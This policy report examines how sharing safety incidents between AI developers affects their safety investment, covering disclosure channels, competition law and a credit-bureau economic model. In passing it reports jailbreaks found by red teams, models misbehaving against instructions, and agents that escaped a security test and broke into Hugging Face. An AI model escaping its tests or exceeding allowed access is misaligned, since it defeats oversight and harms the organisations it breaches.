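# Sharing safety incidents between AI developers and its effect on safety investment

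## What can be shared, and what counts as safety investment

AI developers sometimes tell one another about harm their models caused or nearly caused, and about weaknesses that testers found before release. This kind of sharing is well established in aviation and nuclear power but new among AI developers. People usually defend it as a way to spread lessons, but it may also change how much each company invests in safety. A developer might invest more because others will hear of its failures, or less because a rival's safety work now protects it as well. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this effect among AI developers, so the evidence comes from economic theory and from other industries, especially lending.

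In a hypothetical case, a developer is a few weeks from releasing a model. Its red team, staff who attack the system to find its faults, tries 400 ways of getting the model to help design a dangerous pathogen, and six work. The developer repairs the safeguard and releases the model three weeks late. It suspects that the same six methods would work on its rivals' models, whose users stay exposed if it tells the rivals nothing. Sharing everything would let the rivals repair their own safeguards quickly, but would also show them how the developer tests, how late it is running and where its defences failed.

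### Incidents, near misses and records

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the way people handled it, caused harm or broke a safety limit. A serious incident is one above the threshold of harm or risk at which a reporting rule applies. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An evaluation record is the detailed evidence from a safety test: the methods, transcripts, scores and failures.

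Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own working definition includes near misses as well as harm. Distinguishing the two is useful because reporting rules tend to do so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that not every near miss will meet the threshold for a formal report.

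In the pathogen example, no user obtained anything dangerous, so the finding is hard to call an incident or even a "near miss". Wei and Heim would call the flaw a hazard, a condition in the system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. The developer has an evaluation record with six failures in it, and a rule that covers only incidents would not require the developer to share that record.

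### Four degrees of sharing

| Degree | What others receive | What rivals learn in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident-only sharing | News of serious incidents, and nothing else | Nothing, unless someone later exploits the released model and the event crosses the threshold |
| Summary sharing | A grade, a pass or fail, or an aggregate figure, without the evidence | That the safeguard held in 98.5% of attacks, or that it failed and then passed after repair |
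| Full-record sharing | The evaluation records themselves | The 400 attacks, the model's answers, the six that worked and how the testers scored them |

Options further down the table share more detail, and they also share different kinds of news. Incident-only sharing reports only bad news. A developer with no reported incidents may be careful or lucky, or may have few users, so outsiders can infer little from the lack of reports. A summary can include good news, and it can describe a model that has not yet hurt anyone. But it gives a rival's engineers almost nothing they can use, because they cannot work out from the 98.5% figure which six attacks to block.

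### Who receives the information

A developer also chooses its audience, meaning whoever receives the information and can act on it: rivals, customers, investors, insurers, regulators or the public. If the developer sends the full record to its rivals' safety engineers under a contract like the one Frontier Model Forum members signed in March 2025, they can use it only for defined safety and security purposes. The engineers can repair their own models, but they can't raise the developer's insurance premiums or take their business elsewhere. If the developer instead publishes only the line "failed the first biological safety test", nobody can use it to repair a model, but a hospital choosing between suppliers might well act on it. A brief disclosure can therefore put more pressure on a developer than an exhaustive one, if it reaches people who control the developer's income.

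Another choice is whether to name the developer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sorted incidents by whether they are known to the public or only to a private circle, and by whether the developer is named. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that few serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs. A voluntary scheme in which companies report directly to their regulator will collect few reports if the companies expect fines. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, liability or competitive loss. Its members are the firms that would pay those penalties, which is a reason for some caution, but Wei and Heim's independent comparison supports the same conclusion.

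### Why developers may invest too little to begin with

Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to reducing risk, and the delay it accepts to do so. There are reasons to expect developers to invest too little in safety even without any sharing.

The simplest reason developers may underinvest in safety is that they bear only part of the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Suppose that a developer which spends *e* million dollars on safety leaves an expected harm of 100/*e* million dollars. The sum of spending and expected harm is smallest at *e* = 10, where it is $20 million. A developer that pays for only a quarter of the harm minimises *e* + 25/*e* instead, so it spends only $5 million, and expected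 harm doubles from $10 million to $20 million. Developers may bear an even smaller share of the harm from the largest accidents. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe whose cost exceeds its ability to pay.

Customers could close some of this gap by paying more for safer models, but they would have to see the safety work. Mostly they cannot. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard: one party takes a costly action that others observe only imperfectly, and so does less of it than they would want. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) sets out the classic version, published by the economist Bengt Holmström in 1982. Several agents jointly produce an output Y. Agent *i* chooses effort eᵢ, pays its cost cᵢ(eᵢ) and receives a share αᵢ of what the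 team produces. It therefore adds effort until

αᵢ × ∂Y/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ),

which means until its own share of the extra output just covers the extra cost. The efficient level has the whole of ∂Y/∂eᵢ on the left. Holmström proved that when effort is hidden and the team must divide exactly what it produces, no rule for dividing it will generally bring about efficient effort. Something else has to help, such as monitoring, penalties or an outsider with a claim on what is left over. Public trust in AI companies has some of this structure. If people cannot tell developers apart, one company's carelessness costs all of them, and one company's care earns it only a fraction of the return.

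Adverse selection is a separate problem, in which outsiders cannot see a developer's underlying quality, or type, before they deal with it. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, 2025) restates the economist George Akerlof's argument that markets are inefficient when the uninformed side cannot distinguish high quality from low. Buyers who cannot tell careful AI developers from careless ones will pay both the same price. The careful developer then cannot recover the cost of its extra care, and must cut that spending or fall behind its competitors. An incident report is hard to interpret because it bears on both problems. The developer may have skimped on testing, it may be badly run, or it may have had bad luck.

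Askell and colleagues argue that if coming first in a race between AI companies pays more than coming second, each company gains by moving effort from safety to speed, and its rivals then have reason to follow. All of them can end up with riskier systems and roughly the same places in the race. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early but have not done the same. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive for the company responsible. Their argument requires at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and they acknowledge research suggesting that late entrants often do better. They also deliberately treat companies as pure profit-seekers, as a worst case. They think high trust between developers is one of the conditions that would help them cooperate, and developers will find it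 difficult to trust each other without some knowledge of what the others are doing.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a company that discloses an incident bears the resulting harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the incident shares the benefit. By default, developers therefore have an incentive to report mainly good results, which gives the public, regulators and users a skewed picture. Their suggested remedy includes a neutral third party that collects incident reports under a confidentiality agreement, removes the names and passes on the rest.

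This argument is based on incentives and offers no data on how much developers were holding back. It explains why too little gets shared, but doesn't settle how more sharing would affect safety investment. The remedy also has a tradeoff that gets too little attention. Anonymity makes disclosure less risky, and developers can learn from an anonymous database, but the database puts little pressure on them because customers and insurers can't respond to a failure without knowing whose model failed.

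### A model in which safety is already visible

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) partly answers the question of whether the shortfall would disappear if everyone could see everyone's safety work. In its model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run it as a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, chooses how much safety training to add for its own use, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and extra safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

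Each firm settles on a target level of safety, K. If the provider's work already supplies an amount T, the firm adds max(0, K − T). With K = 10, a rise in T from 4 to 7 cuts the firm's own contribution from 6 to 3, and total safety stays at 10. Competition generally pushes K above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents gains partly by taking sales from its competitors. But competition also shrinks profits, and for some parameter values total investment falls as the market becomes more competitive.

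The provider is more likely to invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, because its safety work helps every firm but bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. The firms would collectively benefit from paying it to do more, but each negotiates only its own fee. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on.

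Tsoy assumes that the firms know the provider's safety level when they bargain, so the shortfall comes from how they divide the gains, and more information would not remove it. This is a reason not to expect disclosure alone to solve the problem, but a limited one, because Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophic risk, and does not include rival developers exchanging safety information.

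### How to measure safety investment

Any claim that sharing raises safety investment needs a measure of that investment, and the published measures are poor. Computing power is perhaps the most concrete. *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, in The Indian Express, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic put safety at 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and at 12% of the computing power for research that AI systems themselves drive. Both figures describe one sample week in July. They are also shares, so they can fall even when the total computing power used for safety rises.

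Spending on safety is harder to trace. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic gave no figure for safety research spending in a draft of its share sale prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, and called the returns on its safety investments unclear. The prospectus was made public on October 26. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, puts the company's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Multiplying that by 6% would not give Anthropic's safety budget, because the company also needs computing power to serve its customers.

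Delaying a model is a sacrifice that rivals can sometimes see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that extra testing before a release risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Anthropic disclosed in its public S-1 filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A company's own account of its motives is weak evidence, though, since a model can be late for many reasons. The account may also depend on the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a company could understate to investors the sacrifices it would stress to regulators.

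Safety investment is hard to measure by counting staff or papers, because it is not always clear which work counts as safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about making better use of human feedback in training. Researchers first developed that technique for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful and easier to sell, so a company could budget for it as either safety or product work. The count also leaves out research that companies keep private, sometimes for good reasons such as hiding a defence from attackers.

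Effort and expected harm need to be measured separately, because even an exact spending figure would not show how safe a developer is. A developer may spend more because its new model is more dangerous, and still end up with a higher risk than before. It may also spend on what its audience evaluates and neglect the rest. In Tsoy's model, a firm halves its own contribution with no loss of safety because someone else has done the work. If shared records make safety work cheap enough, spending can also fall while safety improves.

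### How sharing could change effort

Shared information can affect a developer's safety decisions in several ways. Customers, investors or insurers may offer a developer worse terms after a reported failure, and that prospect can make it work harder to prevent one. This is called the disciplinary effect. More detailed information can weaken the effect, because an audience that already knows a developer is sound may forgive a single failure. A rival's records can make safety work cheaper, but they can also encourage free-riding, where a developer spends less because the rival's work protects it too. Seeing a rival's progress or caution can speed up a race or slow it. A duty to report failures can discourage a developer from looking for them, unless its fear of penalties is sufficiently reduced by a safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties for self-reported failures.

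## What AI developers now report, and to whom

In late 2026, AI developers have several ways to report a safety failure, but none gives rivals the full evaluation records. Six companies privately share the most technical detail with each other. Governments receive reports of serious incidents and keep most of their contents confidential, while the public reads short accounts of single cases. Some of the channels below are still proposals.

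| Channel | What is reported | Who sees it | Deadline | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Parts of the record: weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | Six member companies | Ongoing exchange | Voluntary | Running since March 2025 |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-evaluation | Results of each company's tests on the other's released models | Both companies and the public | None | Voluntary | One exercise, in 2025 |
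| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Incidents and near misses involving AI agents | The exchange and affected organisations | "Timely" notice | Voluntary | Draft of August 2026 |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | Single cases of misbehaviour by its models | Everyone | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | Voluntary | Running since September 2026 |
| Standards body of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Would write rules for incident reports | To be settled | To be settled | Self-regulation | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
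| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents only | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Statute | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | State financial regulator | 72 hours | Statute | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Compliance with the law | Independent auditors | Yearly | Statute | Audits begin in 2028 |
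| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, with their causes | EU and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, then updates | Binding duty, voluntary code | Code's safety chapter in effect since August 2025 |
| Singapore's pilot | Incidents and near misses | Participating countries | To be settled | Voluntary | Proposed in October 2026 |

### Private exchange between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum agreement seems to be the only standing arrangement under which leading developers tell one another about weaknesses in their models. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and the people behind those attempts. Capabilities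 of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The pathogen finding from the earlier example would count as both a vulnerability and a capability of concern. If a member shared the six successful methods, the agreement would let the others use them to build tests, strengthen safeguards and generate training data that closes a known gap. But the categories do not obviously cover the 394 failed attacks, which a rival would also need in order to judge how hard the developer had looked.

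It is difficult to tell how much the members share. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year, but gives no figures or examples. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details of the mechanism were public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also called its implementation and use unclear in an assessment of the leading developers. The Institute found no visible sign that xAI, Elon Musk's company, systematically shares incident data with other developers. The Forum wants to admit more companies, but customers and investors would still not see what the members share with each other.

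The draft SAFE guidelines would involve many more organisations. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, published them in August 2026. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The guidelines cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Members would report cases in which an agent breaks into someone else's computers, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) also lists cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended participants. An organisation that was attacked could therefore report the incident even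 if the developer did not.

The draft also covers near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security specialist Jacob Krell expects these to be the most valuable reports. He argues that breaches get news coverage, but nobody publishes cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails.

SAFE would keep reports confidential and notify affected organisations in a timely way. But it is meant to work within existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, and an industry group cannot grant immunity, so a company that reported a break-in by its own agent could still be sued or fined over it. Under the draft, government agencies could also take part as "non-controlling observers". These risks could make a cautious legal department reluctant to report anything beyond what the company must already disclose.

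### When two rivals tested each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results, which is the closest developers have come to mutual inspection. Felstead cites this as an example of cross-testing, which is useful because a rival's testers may not share the company's blind spots.

The exercise fell well short of full-record sharing. Both companies tested models that were already public, so neither learned about the other's unreleased products. Each recorded how the other's models behaved when tested from outside. As far as the companies described the exercise, neither shared its own internal records, which would show the failures it found before release, how it fixed them, and which ones it decided to accept. If a rival had tested the model in the pathogen example this way, it might have found the same six weak points,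 different ones, or none, but it would not have learned about the three-week delay.

Two proposals from September 2026 would go further. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Musk suggested competing labs test one another's models before release. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Evaluators with that access might see nearly everything in an evaluation record, but a rival would still learn only what the evaluators were free to share.

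### The planned standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The three were exploring a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees US brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan, who said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It had no confirmed chief executive at that point.

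The proposed body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In a summary of The Information's account for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Li Jia (2026) says it would support outside testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify what each company's voluntary promises require of it, and accredit auditors. The reporting rules could matter a good deal because no two companies' disclosures are currently comparable.

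The founders had not decided who could join. They did not expect to evaluate Meta's models or most open models in the first round, and some people in the industry fear that the body will make it harder for open-model developers to compete. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat. The body may therefore standardise reporting among three companies that already talk to each other but have little effect on other developers.

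### How competition law limits these exchanges

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers. Exchanging commercially sensitive information can also break the law if it helps them do so. Felstead considers how these rules might apply to safety cooperation. A pact to pause development once a model crosses a danger threshold could look like a restriction on output, even if the companies have good reasons for it. Sharing test results raises a different problem because it can show a rival what an unreleased product will be able to do.

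In the pathogen example, the developer could describe the six jailbreaks without mentioning its release date, but the full record would reveal that the model is three weeks late. A rival could use this to time its own launch or set its prices. Competition law is therefore a bigger obstacle to sharing full records than to sharing narrow technical warnings. The Frontier Model Forum addresses this by limiting the categories of information members share and the purposes for which they may use it.

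Uncertainty about the law may deter companies from sharing information even when doing so is legal, which is Felstead's main concern. Until 2024, the two US antitrust agencies had joint guidelines in which they recognised that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

The companies have since disagreed about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety standards. A few days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need one to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane's view is easier to accept for shared test methods than for an agreement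 to slow down. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, as Fladgate reports. He thinks they may be trying to protect themselves from new competitors.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The Forum's members already exchange similar information, so the bill would mostly make existing practice safer. Claims Journal reported in September that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, and that no AI proposal had much chance of passing before the end of the year.

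### What developers tell the public

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. It did find reports on misuse. OpenAI had published at least eight since February 2024, about state-linked hackers and influence campaigns it had caught using its systems. These reports can help other developers, but they mostly show a company catching someone else's wrongdoing, so the company has little to lose by publishing them.

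In September 2026 OpenAI began to report its models' misbehaviour more regularly. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that the people in charge did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the process in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. Legal or security obligations can delay the details of any case.

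These deadlines are short compared with OpenAI's earlier practice. One of the six cases dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it. OpenAI admits that it often used to hold cases back until it could publish several together, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company still chooses what to disclose, and no outsider has a vote. Employees who want to publish a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

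Each report describes what happened, any harm it caused and how OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI warns that individual cases do not show how often its models misbehave, so they are a poor basis for comparing it with competitors. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

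Other public documents contain less. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which collects companies' answers to a common questionnaire, OpenAI says that both people and automated systems test its models by attacking them before release. The answer doesn't include any model's results, so it gives less information than a pass or fail would.

### What the law requires

California was the first US state to legislate on this, with SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that under the law, developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies get some power to check. Part of that evidence comes from reports of what the law calls "critical safety incidents".

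SB 53, as enacted in 2025, sets a high threshold for reporting. A developer must report theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with them, if it results in death or injury. It must also report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and any harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it must report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The six successful attacks in the pathogen example meet none of these conditions.

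The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must publish anonymous, aggregated summaries each year. Rivals will therefore learn roughly what kinds of incident have happened, but not whose models were involved, and they will not receive the evidence.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's framework but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and directs reports to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that Illinois' SB 315 also draws on California's law but adds an annual independent compliance audit from 2028. The audits may matter more for safety investment than the incident reports, because an auditor can examine a developer that has had no incidents. Tam adds that several bills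 in Congress would make incident reporting mandatory nationwide, but none had become law by November 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Signatories must report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute. They must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. California requires only a short, plain statement of what happened. European authorities therefore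 receive more detail than California's, but they must protect trade secrets, and a developer's rivals have no right to see the reports.

OpenAI has signed this code, but it said in September 2026 that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that the code already gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code sets clear deadlines for serious incidents, but it probably doesn't cover smaller ones, such as a model uploading a workbook to a public website against instructions. Several of OpenAI's six cases were of this smaller kind.

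Chinese rules require developers to report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute describes this as a system for controlling information, with no direct link to catastrophic risks.

### Near misses and the gaps in the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI. This is unsurprising, because most of the state's definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with others in the industry.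 Other developers had to rely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators chose to publish.

Kara argues that this is typical. The public heard about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. He recommends that those rules cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, including near misses. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and regulators would check that developers made them and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry.

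The Frontier Model Forum is wary of extending mandatory reporting to near misses, which it would leave to voluntary channels. It argues that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with minor cases and discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily, particularly if taking part in a private exchange could trigger a duty to report. The danger of overload is real, but too little is public about the Forum's own exchange to show that voluntary sharing works. A rule limited to the worst near misses, such as an agent that gains access to an outside system but does no damage there, would address part of the objection.

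Companies may still hesitate to describe a failure that nobody else has noticed. Kara therefore recommends trying safe harbours for candid, early reports. Australia has not yet decided whether to offer such protection. Its government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly, with significant penalties for breaking the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement mentioned no limit on how officials could use the information. A government review published the same day recommended exploring protections for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

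On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed starting on a smaller scale, with a pilot in which willing countries would agree on common incident categories and work out how to exchange reports securely. In The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he cites aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. He also notes that information about the safety of frontier models now comes from the companies that develop them, but the governments and businesses that use the models also encounter serious failures. If those users could report too, a developer would have less control over which of its models' failures others learned about.

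## Why reporting only failures can raise effort: the credit-bureau model

Like outsiders judging AI developers, banks can't see how hard a borrower works to avoid failing, and at first they can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. Many banks therefore tell one another who has defaulted, often through a credit bureau, which pools lenders' payment records and gives each lender access. The US National Retail Credit Association noted in its 1949 manual that people take more care over their bills when they know a bureau keeps a record.

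*Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999; final version 2000) presents a model in which banks can get more effort from borrowers by sharing only defaults than by sharing everything they know. If the same holds for AI developers, sharing only incidents could lead to more safety investment than sharing full records. Nobody appears to have built an equivalent model for AI developers, so the comparison depends on how well the assumptions about lending fit them.

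### Two banks, two loans and two kinds of borrower

The model has two competing banks and a large number of entrepreneurs. A share g of the entrepreneurs are able, and the rest are unable. Each entrepreneur needs a loan of 1 for a first project and, after it ends, another loan of 1 for a second. An able entrepreneur's project succeeds with probability p, while an unable entrepreneur's project always fails. A failed project earns nothing, and entrepreneurs have no savings, so they repay nothing when a project fails. They can still apply for the second loan if the first project failed.

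Able entrepreneurs choose p by deciding how much effort to put in, for example in finding a good manager or preparing a business plan. The banks can't write this effort into a contract, because no court could verify it. Each further increase in p takes more effort than the one before. Unable entrepreneurs make no effort and apply for loans only because they enjoy being in business.

Everything happens in a fixed order:

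1. The banks commit to what they will share.
2. Able entrepreneurs choose their effort, once, for both projects.
3. The banks set the rate for the first loan without knowing who is able.
4. The first projects succeed or fail, and each bank learns which of its own customers are able.
5. The banks share what they agreed to share and set rates for the second loan.

The entrepreneurs choose their effort before the banks share anything, so sharing can influence them only through what they expect to pay later.

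### How sharing changes the price of the second loan

Suppose first that the banks share nothing. An able entrepreneur's own bank now knows she is able, but the rival bank can't distinguish her from the unable customers who would also accept its offer. The rival would have to charge enough to cover its losses on them, so her own bank can charge just under that rate and still profit. Both banks foresee these profits, so they compete for new customers with cheap first loans that lose money, and they break even over the two loans.

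If the banks share everything, both know which entrepreneurs are able. Competition lowers the rate on the second loan until it just covers the losses from able entrepreneurs' failures. Since the banks expect no later profit, they stop subsidising the first loan, so an able entrepreneur pays more at the start and less later. Defaulting on the first loan doesn't change her second rate, because both banks know she is able and treat the default as bad luck.

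If the banks share only defaults, the rival can see that an entrepreneur failed but not whether she is able. Anyone who repaid must be able, since the unable always fail. Anyone who defaulted could be either, and the probability that a defaulter is able is

g(1 − p) / [g(1 − p) + (1 − g)].

The fraction is the number of able entrepreneurs who failed divided by the number of all entrepreneurs who failed. It is always lower than g, so a default makes an entrepreneur look worse than average. The rival would therefore charge her a high rate, which lets her own bank charge almost as much, even though it knows she is able.

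Default carries a stigma only while the borrower's ability is hidden. If her bank also told the rival bank that she was able, the rival would ignore the default and offer her the ordinary rate. Full sharing therefore removes the penalty for default, and with it her extra reason to make an effort.

For any given p, the two loans cost an able entrepreneur the same in total under all three arrangements. If c is what a bank itself pays for the money it lends, the expected sum of the two rates is

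T = (c/p) × (1 + g)/g.

Let Y be what a successful project earns. An entrepreneur who makes both projects more likely to succeed gains 2Y, less the repayments T that she owes when they do succeed. With no sharing or full sharing, she adds effort until

2Y − T = marginal cost of effort.

With defaults only, avoiding a default also lowers her second rate, so the condition becomes

2Y − T + p × (rate after a default − rate after repayment) = marginal cost of effort.

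The additional term is the disciplinary effect. It includes p because she pays the second rate only if her second project succeeds.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers, not Padilla and Pagano's. Money costs the banks 1, a successful project earns 7, 80% of entrepreneurs are able, and the marginal cost of effort is 20p. Rates include repayment of the loan, so an entrepreneur who borrows 1 at a rate of 3 owes 3. For each arrangement, the table shows the outcome with the most effort.

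| | No sharing | Full sharing | Defaults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| First rate | 2.22 | 2.78 | 2 |
| Second rate | 2.78 | 2.22 | 3 after a default, 2 otherwise |
| Expected sum of rates, T | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Disciplinary effect | 0 | 0 | 0.50 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 |
| Marginal gain from effort | 14 − 5 = 9 | 14 − 5 = 9 | 14 − 4.5 + 0.5 = 10 |
| Marginal cost of effort, 20p | 9 | 9 | 10 |

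The rate of 3 depends on how many defaulters are able. Among 100 entrepreneurs with p = 0.50, 40 of the 80 able ones succeed and 40 default, as do all 20 unable ones. Two-thirds of the 60 defaulters are therefore able. A random defaulter repays a second loan with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so a bank that lends 1 must charge 3 to get its money back on average. Entrepreneurs who repaid their first loan are certainly able and will repay again half the time, so they pay 2.

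The efficient level of effort is 0.70, where the marginal cost of 14 equals the full income from both projects. Entrepreneurs exert less effort than this because banks can't see how hard they work. If an entrepreneur works harder, her interest rate stays the same, and part of the gain goes to the bank because she repays more often. Sharing defaults closes only a fifth of the gap between 0.45 and 0.70.

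About half of that improvement comes directly from the penalty. If T had stayed at 5, p would have risen only to about 0.47. The rest comes from lower interest rates, which banks can offer once able entrepreneurs default less often, and which let entrepreneurs keep more when they succeed. Able entrepreneurs end up better off despite the penalty. Their expected income after repayments and the cost of effort rises from about 2.03 to 2.25.

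### Several possible outcomes, and sometimes too much effort

The same example also has worse outcomes. If the banks expect no effort, they refuse to lend, so nobody has a reason to make an effort. Another outcome combines little effort with expensive loans. Without sharing, it occurs at p = 0.25, where the two rates add up to 9 and the marginal gain is only 5, equal to the marginal cost. No entrepreneur can escape alone, because the banks set rates by how hard they expect able entrepreneurs to work in general.

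Sharing defaults doesn't prevent this outcome. With defaults only, the corresponding level of effort is about 0.23, slightly worse than 0.25. Padilla and Pagano's ranking compares the highest level of effort possible under each arrangement, but their model doesn't determine which level a market will actually reach.

Full sharing can also shut down lending that would survive without it. A bank can afford to lose money on first loans only if it expects later profits, and it can't expect them if it has to share everything. In the example, banks that share nothing will lend as long as able entrepreneurs succeed at least 16.1% of the time. Full sharing raises that threshold to 17.9%, while sharing only defaults raises it slightly, to 16.2%.

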